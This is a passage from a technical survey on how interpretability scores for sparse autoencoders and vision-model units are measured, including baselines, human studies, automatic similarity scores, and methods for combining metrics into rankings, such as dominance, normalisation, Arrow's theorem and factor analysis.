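| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.806 | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.766 | 0.077 | 0.014 | 0.053 |

Gemma's layer 12 ranks last by raw score and by margin over the frozen decoder, but it ranks first by margin over the soft-frozen decoder and almost ties for first by margin over the frozen encoder. A ranking by margin therefore depends on the choice of baseline. For probing, the frozen encoder is the most defensible baseline because its activation patterns are the most random.

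Subtracting the baseline also adds its uncertainty to that of the trained dictionary. With three runs each, the standard errors of these margins are between 0.017 and 0.035, so most of the reorderings in the table could be due to chance. For example, with the soft-frozen baseline, the advantage of Gemma's layer 12 over Llama is 0.048, with a standard error of about 0.04.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap separately for each score. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data, adopts part of this recommendation by including 18 frozen-decoder runs alongside 90 ordinary ones.

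## Vision models: automatic concept scores and human judgement

Human evidence about language-model dictionaries is limited. In the transcoder comparisons, for example, it came from researchers reading about 50 latents per dictionary. Experiments on image models have been much larger, one with more than 1,900 paid participants, so researchers can compare automatic scores with human judgement on hundreds of vision-model units.

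### Counting concept detectors

Many image models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), in which each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image. This produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the unit responds at each position. If the map is high wherever there is a dog and low elsewhere, the unit detects dogs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a score for whole networks. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that the concept covers. The procedure is:

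1. Run every image through the network and record each unit's activation map.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions of every concept.
5. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap is above a cutoff.
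6. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in an image and $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where the sums run over images. The cutoff is 0.04, which is lenient. Suppose a unit's marked regions and the dog regions cover the same total area. An IoU of 0.04 then means that they share about 8% of it, so 92% of the unit's strongest responses could fall outside dogs. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cutoff surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of at most 0.30. It also objects that the overlap doesn't reveal whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

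The cutoff is still well above chance for any one concept. If dogs cover 0.5% of all pixels, a unit whose marked regions fell at random would have an IoU of about 0.0025. For very common concepts, the cutoff is too strict. Each unit marks only about 0.5% of the total area, so a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels can't reach 0.04 even if every marked pixel lies inside it. Broden's eleven colour labels together cover every pixel, so one or two colours may well be impossible to detect.

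Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes detected more distinct concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because one scene contains many objects.

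This ranking partly rewards width. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's last convolutional layer of 256 units with one of 768 and removed some later layers, the network had many more distinct detectors, although its accuracy was half a point lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the paper, acknowledges that the score also depends on the list of concepts. A unit that responds to something recognisable but unlisted adds nothing to the score.

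Human raters saw the 15 image patches that activated an AlexNet unit most and decided whether a label described most of them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, so the score underrates those layers.

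Bau and colleagues also tested whether interpretability follows from accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes all 256 units. The network's outputs don't change if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. A score for single units can therefore rank two networks very differently even when their outputs are identical.

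### Can people predict what activates a unit?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a task from psychophysics, the study of perception through people's choices between stimuli, instead of a list of concepts. For each unit, a participant sees nine images that activate it very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant then chooses which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 0.5. Participants don't have to name what the unit detects.

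The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were a ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier), the vision transformer ViT-B, and two CLIP models. The CLIP models learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, while the ordinary versions learned from about 1 million images.

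The researchers drew at least 84 random units from each model, 767 in all, and collected 30 answers per unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers ran the experiment partly because the superposition hypothesis predicts that a larger network needs to pack fewer concepts into each unit.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and larger models and models trained on more data did no better. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and ConvNeXt and ViT were worse. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, because scores varied considerably between units, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the researchers' pilot study. With 84 units per model, two averages have to differ by roughly 0.045 to be distinguishable at the 95% level, before any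 correction for comparing 36 pairs of models. The ranking is therefore mostly near-ties, but the results do rule out a large benefit from scale.

The order of the models also depended on how the researchers explained each unit. In a second condition, they replaced the natural example images with synthetic ones optimized to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Participants did worse on every model tested. With synthetic images, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly better than every model except GoogLeNet, which it had not done with natural images. Units that were easy to understand from natural images were not reliably easy to understand from synthetic ones. A unit's scores in the two conditions correlated moderately for a few models, but there was no general trend.

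The 80% figure applies only to extreme images. For ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with the same example images but took the new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units with high accuracy on the easy version did not necessarily have high accuracy on the harder ones. A ranking of units by their most extreme images is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand them on more ordinary images, and the same could be true of rankings of models.

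The researchers also looked for an easy way to predict which units people would understand. They expected units that are active on few images to be easier to understand, because such units should respond to something specific, but they found no meaningful relation between sparseness and the human score. This is evidence from human judgements against assuming that sparser always means more interpretable, though it doesn't apply directly to L0, which describes a whole dictionary.

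### The two rankings side by side

The human experiment and Network Dissection have little overlap. Both tested GoogLeNet and a ResNet, though not the same ResNet.

| | Network Dissection | Human choice task |
|---|---|---|
| Order | ResNet-152 ahead of GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet at least level with ResNet-50 |
| Layers | Last convolutional layer | Random layers throughout the network |
| Training images | ImageNet (objects) or Places (scenes) | ImageNet |
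| Score for a model | Number of distinct listed concepts | Average accuracy over sampled units |

The Zimmermann paper cites Network Dissection as background but does not compute a rank correlation with it. A correlation based on this one pair could only be 1 or −1.

The two orders could differ even if both scores were perfectly accurate, because Network Dissection's score is a total and the human score is an average over units. Suppose one layer has 2,000 units, of which 300 are detectors covering 100 different concepts, and another has 500 units, of which 250 are detectors covering 80. The first layer ranks higher by Network Dissection's count. But half of the second layer's units are detectors, compared with 15% of the first's, so the second would probably score higher on the human task. The count is more useful for learning how many concepts can be found in a network, while the average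 is more useful to someone who has to make sense of whichever units turn out to matter.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running the human task on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), using DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

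Let $q^+$ be the new image that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that activates it weakly. The method averages each new image's similarity to the nine strong examples and subtracts its average similarity to the nine weak ones. This gives $\Delta_+$ for $q^+$ and $\Delta_-$ for $q^-$. The probability of choosing correctly is then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{0.16}\right)$$

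where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.1, and $p$ is about 0.92. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The paper prints the formula with 0.16 as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the constant must be a divisor. It is the only setting fitted to human data, using 5% of the units.

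The machine score reproduced the human ranking of models with a Spearman's rho of 0.94, but some of that agreement was easy to achieve. The comparison has 14 points for nine models because the human experiment tested two of the models in several settings. Those settings include the harder versions of the task, which any reasonable score would rank below the easy one.

Checking whether a similarity measure ranks models as humans do is a weak test of whether it can stand in for human judgement, because mediocre measures can pass it. Two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, ranked models as well as DreamSim did, with a rho of 0.95 and 0.96. But for individual units, their correlations with human scores were only about 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.80 for DreamSim.

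The result for individual units is much better evidence. Each human score comes from about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that the resulting noise would limit even an ideal score to a correlation of about 0.82. They also used the machine score to predict human results in advance. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they computed it for every untested unit, picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each model, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on high-scoring units, worst on low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. On the new data, rho was 0.81.

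Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, almost all of them from a public library. GoogLeNet ranked first. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the differences came from the hardest units, since every model had many easy ones. Wider layers tended to score higher, consistent with Network Dissection's result for the widened AlexNet.

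More accurate models tended to get lower machine scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.55 between the score and ImageNet accuracy (the text and a figure give slightly different values). The human experiment had found no such relation when it used natural images. But with nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a correlation of this size.

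Network Dissection had found the opposite. Networks whose last layer had more object detectors did better when reused to recognise human actions in photographs. The two findings use different scores and different definitions of accuracy. Network Dissection's comparison also mixed networks trained with and without human labels, which formed two separate clusters, and much of its correlation may come from the gap between them.

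When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the data, the machine score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined while accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with complex ones. In Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, detectors for objects and parts only began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through its data. So the machine score may peak at about the point where object and part detectors, which rank highest in Network Dissection, start to appear, although the networks and datasets differ.

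The machine score was also above chance for the untrained ResNet-50. The example images suggest that its units responded largely to colour, so even random units picked out images that look alike. A high score therefore doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. Random controls exposed the same weakness in language-model explanation scores.

In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the units of an ordinary image-model layer with the latents of two types of SAE trained on it and found no systematic difference in interpretability scores. If this holds up, it would count against SAEs, whose main purpose is to provide units that are easier to understand. But the score only measures whether the images at each extreme of a unit's activation look alike, and polysemantic neurons could score well if their strongest images all come from one of their concepts.

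Later work has used AI models as raters alongside people. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on generating images that explain SAE latents, four people and two AI models rated pictures for 100 latents on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced each picture. All six gave the highest scores to the method the paper proposes. They were comparing ways of illustrating latents, so their agreement doesn't show that AI raters would rank models or dictionaries as people do.

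### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ranked SAEs by how well their latents match human labels, then tested whether those latents respond correctly when the image changes. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 latents, usually with 32 active per image. The labels came from CUB, which has photographs of birds with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 types of object.

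To compute the matching score, Klotz and colleagues treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector, active or inactive on an image, and calculate its F1 for each attribute. Using only the best latent would penalise splitting, as the coverage score for chess does, so they build a group. They pick the best latent, remove the images it covers, add the latent that best matches the remaining images, and repeat until F1 stops improving or the group has three latents. An image counts as positive if any latent in the group is active.

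As with the random dictionaries for language models, extra width raises the score by chance. An untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents in every set-up. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score at each width, which makes comparisons across widths fairer.

A latent can match a label and still respond to something else. One latent matched to "sports ball" had four tennis images as its strongest examples, one of them with no ball in it. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image-editing model to produce pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird gains one attribute and loses another, for example when its breast changes from solid to spotted. In 2,534 pairs, an object disappears from a scene. The test then checks whether the matched latents switch on or off accordingly:

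$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average change in activity (1 for active, 0 for inactive) of the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. If the "spotted" latents go from being active on 20% of the images to 80%, and the "solid" latents from 70% to 30%, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The maximum score is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where nothing is added, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

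The results for CLIP show how the two scores change as dictionaries grow.

| Dataset and type | Matching score | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Birds, BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score |
| Birds, Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score |
| Birds, JumpReLU | Mostly rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable |
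| Scenes, TopK and BatchTopK | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls |
| Scenes, JumpReLU | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Scenes, Matryoshka | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |

Wider TopK dictionaries match labels better but respond less correctly to edits. This pattern is weaker for JumpReLU and absent for Matryoshka. On DINOv2, the decline in correct responses was milder, and for birds the Matryoshka dictionaries responded best at the largest widths. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, which is reasonable for TopK on CLIP but less clearly right for the others.

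Too little training data may explain part of the decline on birds. Reconstruction error on new bird images rose with width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. This explanation doesn't work for scenes, where reconstruction kept improving with width but the response to edits was best at intermediate widths for three of the four dictionary types. SAEBench found a similar conflict over width in language models. Dictionaries of the same width can also differ in ways that reconstruction doesn't show. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs on artificial data imitating paired images and captions. Both explained at least 99% of the variance, but the way one used its latents matched the true features with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the other.

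Klotz and colleagues describe their two scores as positively correlated. Across dictionary types and widths, this was true for birds but not for scenes, where the correlation was near zero when matching used groups of latents and negative when it used single latents. Both scores compare the same dictionaries with the same labels, so the disagreement on scenes can't be due to a different choice of concepts. It could still come from errors in the edited images or from noise, since the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for these comparisons.

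### Which vision scores can detect an untrained dictionary?

Klotz and colleagues computed their own scores and three existing ones for trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations. A useful score should be clearly higher for the trained SAEs than for the other two.

| Score | What it measures | Trained against untrained and random |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | F1 between latents and labels | Clearly higher |
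| TAPAScore | Response to edited images | Near zero for both controls |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference |
| FMS | How well a predictor can link latents to attributes | Little difference on birds, lower for controls on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding | Highest for the untrained SAE |

Only the researchers' own two scores passed on both datasets. CKNNA fails because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained encoder can keep similar images close together without learning any concepts. MS probably fails for a reason similar to why an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the machine score. Both scores depend on whether images look alike, and a random direction also groups similar images.

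The comparison is somewhat unfair to MS and FMS, which were designed for single latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole dictionary and acknowledge that this is only a proxy. TAPAScore's formula also gives it an advantage. An untrained SAE's latents match an attribute by chance, so an edit should switch them on about as often as off, and the average change is close to zero at any width. TAPAScore is therefore a good test for learned structure, but this doesn't show that small differences between two trained dictionaries are meaningful.

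Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups of latents switched on or off when an edit did not touch the attributes they were matched to. This happened in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. They regard these figures as low and leave them out of TAPAScore. But this means a dictionary could score well on the edited attribute even if many latents for other attributes also change. Some of these changes may come from errors in the image pairs. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had not flagged, they rejected 10.7%, and they estimate that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs in the final set contain errors.

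The labels also limit the scores. In one case, a latent correctly picked out a striped breast that the annotators had missed, and the score counted it as an error. However, linear probes trained directly on the labels matched the bird attributes much better than any SAE did, which suggests that noisy labels are not the main reason for the SAEs' low scores. Some latents matched to orange upper parts responded to birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its location. For purple underparts, which are rare in the data, none of the four images that activated the latent most strongly showed the attribute.

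## Combining several scores into one ranking

Someone who has to pick one dictionary needs a rule for weighing scores that disagree. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to provide one for SAEBench. They argue that any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs, because users have different priorities and the eight scores differ in scale and noise.

Karvonen and colleagues gave a shorter version of this argument when they announced the benchmark in December 2024. A reader quoted it in the comments and asked whether automated research systems could use the scores to find better dictionaries, such as ones that improve some scores without worsening any. The reader also asked whether adding more scores would help. Karvonen thought SAEs could be a good early target, because training six dictionaries with 16,000 latents costs about a dollar. But an automated system would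 still need a rule for deciding when a new dictionary is better than an old one.

### Ranking only the clear cases

The most cautious rule is dominance, which ranks one dictionary above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It needs no weights or common scale. Researchers already use it with two scores, since the sparsity–reconstruction frontier consists of the dictionaries that no other dictionary dominates on L0 and fidelity.

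Dominance ranks one dictionary above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, so with many scores it leaves most pairs unranked. If the scores were unrelated, one of two dictionaries would dominate the other half the time with two scores, but less than 1% of the time with eight. Adding a score can only reduce the number of ranked pairs, unless it breaks an exact tie. In SAEBench, neither BatchTopK nor Matryoshka dominates the other at low L0, because BatchTopK leads on loss recovered and Matryoshka leads on absorption.

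Noise can also create false improvements. If a new dictionary is exactly as good as the old one and the errors in the eight scores are independent, the new one will come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 tries. Testing 1,000 such dictionaries would produce about four false improvements.

Ignoring differences smaller than the noise doesn't fully solve this. Suppose three dictionaries have explanation scores of 0.840, 0.830 and 0.820, and the smallest reliable difference is 0.016. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

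### Averages that depend on the other candidates

To rank every pair, researchers usually rescale each score and add up the results. Min–max normalisation gives the worst candidate on each score 0 and the best 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Suppose dictionary X scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two tests, and dictionary Y scores 0.70 and 0.75. The table shows their normalised totals when a third dictionary, Z, is added to the comparison.

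| Scores of Z | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 and 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.73 = 1.73 | 0.00 + 1.00 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 and 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 | 0.83 + 1.00 = 1.83 | 0.67 |

The winner changes even though X and Y keep the same scores and Z comes last both times. A very low score for Z stretches the scale of that test, which shrinks the gap between X and Y on it. In the first row, Y's lead on the second test counts for only 0.27, while X's lead on the first counts for a full point.

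Average ranks reverse in the same way. With the first Z, X ranks first on one score and second on the other, for an average of 1.5, while Y ranks third and first, for an average of 2. With the second Z, X averages 2 and Y averages 1.5.

Adding a model to a combined ranking can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that this happened in 44 of the 57 subjects of a benchmark that scores language models on exam questions. On world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus had been ahead of GPT-3.5 and fell behind it, partly because Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's speed rank. Researchers who propose a new type of SAE also choose which types to compare it with,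 so including a weak baseline could change which of the stronger types ranks higher.

Min–max normalisation can also turn noise into large differences. Chanin estimates that two dictionaries scored once each must differ by at least 0.035 on SAEBench's one-latent probing for the difference to be reliable. If all candidates are within 0.03 of each other, normalisation still gives the highest a score of 1 and the lowest a score of 0.

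Scaling scores between fixed reference points removes the dependence on other candidates. On RAVEL, for example, doing nothing scores 0.49 and the method trained on labelled examples scores 0.87, so a dictionary that scores 0.720 is 61% of the way between them, whichever other dictionaries are being ranked. The difficulty is then choosing the reference points, because the earlier comparisons with partly random dictionaries showed that different baselines can give different rankings.

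The type of average can also change the ranking. Ye and colleagues tested an SAE and a transcoder for Gemma's layer 13. The SAE scored 0.002 on cause and 0.985 on isolation, and the transcoder scored 0.010 and 0.940. RAVEL's ordinary mean of the two scores puts the SAE ahead, 0.494 to 0.475. The harmonic mean, which AxBench uses for steering, is near zero if either score is near zero. It puts the transcoder ahead, 0.020 to 0.004, and shows much more clearly that both did badly.

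### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority puts one dictionary ahead of another if more scores favour it, without rescaling the scores or converting them to ranks. But the results can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Dictionary | Explanation | Probing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

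Dictionary A beats B on explanation and loss recovered, B beats C on explanation and probing, and C beats A on probing and loss recovered. So for any dictionary, another beats it on two of the three scores.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has some problem of this kind. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
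- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter puts A ahead of B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter always decides.

Each way of ranking dictionaries gives up a different condition.

| Method | Condition it gives up |
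|---|---|
| Using one score alone, such as fidelity at a given L0 | Non-dictatorship |
| Dominance | A complete ranking |
| Average ranks | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Pairwise majority | A ranking without cycles |

Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine several rankings into one. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (2024) notes that machine learning usually produces scores instead, and that later work has extended the theorem to them. A sum of raw scores with fixed weights does give a complete ranking in which the order of two items doesn't depend on a third. But it uses the size of each difference, so it requires a claim such as "0.01 of probing accuracy counts as much as 0.02 of loss recovered". If nobody can justify that claim, the sum doesn't really avoid the problem the theorem describes.

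Universal domain is the easiest condition to give up, because interpretability scores do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues tested the exam benchmark for patterns that rule out cycles. Three slightly different accuracy metrics never produced a cycle. One accuracy metric combined with speed and output length produced a consistent ranking in 81% of cases. Across all the combinations they tested, 94% produced a consistent ranking, compared with 67% for random rankings. Each combination had only three to five models, and a wider search found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

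The scores of sparse dictionaries may be single-peaked. For one type of dictionary trained at several L0 values, this means that as L0 increases, each score improves up to its best L0 and then gets worse. With an odd number of such scores, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking, and the dictionary at the median of the best L0 values ranks first. Any dictionary with a higher L0 loses to it on every score that peaks at or below the median, which is more than half of them. Likewise, any dictionary with a lower L0 loses to it on every score that peaks at or above the median.

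Four of the seven scores for which SAEBench reports a best L0 do best at high L0. The median is therefore in the high group, and a majority vote would probably choose an L0 above 400, where RAVEL and TPP do best. Dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, would still leave the median in the high group. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150, which gives more weight to the scores that are best for sparser dictionaries. That is sensible for people who read the active latents, but a count of the scores doesn't support it. The assumption that each score has a single peak might also fail, because Gao and colleagues found misleadingly good explanation scores at an L0 of 512, which could create a second peak.

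When a full ranking is impossible, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one candidate that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it, and choose from it according to the user's priorities. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 had a single candidate that beat the rest. In 18 of the remaining 19, the method produced a shortlist.

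### Choosing the scores and the weights

The choice of scores can matter as much as the rule for combining them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed results for about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Ranking the models by their average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks gave six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes.

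Rankings on other benchmarks also depend on which tasks are included and how the scores are combined. On a vision benchmark with three groups of tasks, each group had a different winner. On a set of 46 Atari games, the mean and the median ranked the methods differently, because the methods far outscore people on a few games and those scores dominate the mean.

SAEBench has eight scores, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them to report. Karvonen and colleagues count Matryoshka SAEs as best on five of the eight. Matryoshka SAEs would therefore lead on at least three of the four reported scores in 35 of the 70 selections, and on only one score in 5 of the selections.

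Weighting all eight SAEBench scores equally gives more weight to categories with more tests. Four scores measure whether concepts are separated (SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning) and only one measures reconstruction, so separating concepts gets half the total weight and reconstruction an eighth. Dehghani and colleagues describe averaging within groups first, which would give each of SAEBench's four categories a quarter. This would move weight away from concept separation, where Matryoshka mostly scores best, and towards reconstruction, where BatchTopK does.

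Weights are easier to defend when they come from a particular use. If $w$ is the weight on the first score in the earlier example, X beats Y when

$$0.80w + 0.60(1-w) > 0.70w + 0.75(1-w)$$

which holds when $w$ is above 0.6. Publishing this threshold is more useful than publishing a winner, because readers can compare it with their own priorities, and no third dictionary can change it.

Some uses call for a minimum standard instead of a weight, like the limit on damage to unrelated knowledge in SAEBench's unlearning test.

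The weights in a combined score can also differ from what they appear to be. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that a few tasks could account for most of the score on one leaderboard for agents that speed up programs. It recommends publishing each task's share of the total and comparing candidates under rules that match the intended use.

### A composite score for sparse autoencoders

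*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) combines several measurements into one interpretability score for SAEs. It is designed to work without a language model as a judge. Its dataset has 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, for example, a computer is immensely powerful in one story and can't compute anything in the other.

For each pair, they average each latent's value over the tokens of each story, which gives two lists of values, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score $C$ comes from the latent that differs most between the two stories. The independence score $I$ comes from the latent whose total over both stories is furthest from its average over all story pairs. The final score subtracts a penalty for the number of active latents, $S$:

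$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

They compared the result with SAEBench's interpretability scores, apparently the automated-explanation scores, for 48 public SAEs.

| Version | Pairs in the same order | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| $C + I$ | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| $C + I - S$ | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| $C + I - 0.25\,S$ | 77.3% | 0.71 |
| As above, averaging over latents | 70.9% | 0.58 |
| As above, counting unusual latents | 56.3% | 0.19 |

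Agreement on 77.3% of pairs corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.55, ignoring ties. This figure is probably too high for new dictionaries, because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 by maximising agreement on the same 48 SAEs. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores. The SAEBench scores disagree most on these SAEs.

Part of the agreement may come from L0 alone. Explanation scores tend to fall as L0 rises, so subtracting a sparsity penalty should bring the two rankings closer regardless of the story results. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by L0 alone, which would be the natural control.

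The method also has a problem as described, because it rescales the differences between the stories to run from 0 to 1 and then takes the largest, which would always be 1. The worked example gives values of 109 and 196, so any rescaling probably happens at a later stage. If it happens across dictionaries, the score has the same weakness as the totals for X and Y.

The composite generally agrees with explanation scores where SAEBench's measures conflict. It rates wider dictionaries higher, although most types get worse on absorption and SCR as they get wider. It also ranks p-annealing SAEs near the top, although they come next to last on loss recovered. Gulko and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap filter during development and reporting several metrics in a final evaluation. This seems right, since a score tuned to match another can save money but can't provide independent evidence that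 either measures interpretability.

### Testing for a single quantity

Averaging makes sense without any policy choice if all the scores are noisy readings of the same thing, as with several thermometers in one room. Suppose every dictionary has some true quality $q$, and each score $j$ is

$$s_j = a_j\, q + e_j$$

where $a_j$ is how strongly the score depends on quality, $e_j$ is an error unrelated to the other errors, and $q$ and every $s_j$ have a variance of 1. The correlation between two scores is then $a_j a_k$. This makes a prediction that data can contradict, because for any four scores

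$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

If four scores are correlated only because they all depend on one property, with dependences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three ways of splitting them into two pairs give the same result: the product of the two within-pair correlations is 0.302. If instead the first two scores measured one property and the last two another, the correlations might be 0.7 between scores of the same property and 0.1 between scores of different properties. The products would then be 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. A total would mix two quantities, and the choice of weights would reflect a preference between them.

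The scores' errors have to be unrelated, so the scores need to come from different methods and different data. In SAEBench, SCR, TPP and probing don't meet this condition because they share datasets. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), on metrics for generated text, recommends tables showing the correlations between scores for each combination of property and measurement method. Scores of the same property should correlate even when the methods differ, and scores of different properties should not. The paper also recommends factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying quantities a set of scores reflects.

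For dictionaries, the analysis could go like this:

1. Make a table with one row per dictionary and one column per score, and reverse the scores for which lower is better.
2. Remove the effect of L0 and width. If two scores each correlate at 0.8 with L0 and at 0.64 with each other, L0 explains the whole of the correlation between them.
3. Estimate the factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which did this for language-model benchmarks, prefers principal axis factoring to principal component analysis because it uses only the variation that scores share. Several of its principal components depended on a single task.
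4. Repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size, and keep only the factors that explain more than the random ones do.
5. Repeat it on subsets of the dictionaries.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study from another field, had seven language models rate texts on several properties. For sentiment, the first component explained 85% of the variation and weighted the seven models almost equally, so averaging their ratings is reasonable. The first component explained only 60% on average across all the properties.

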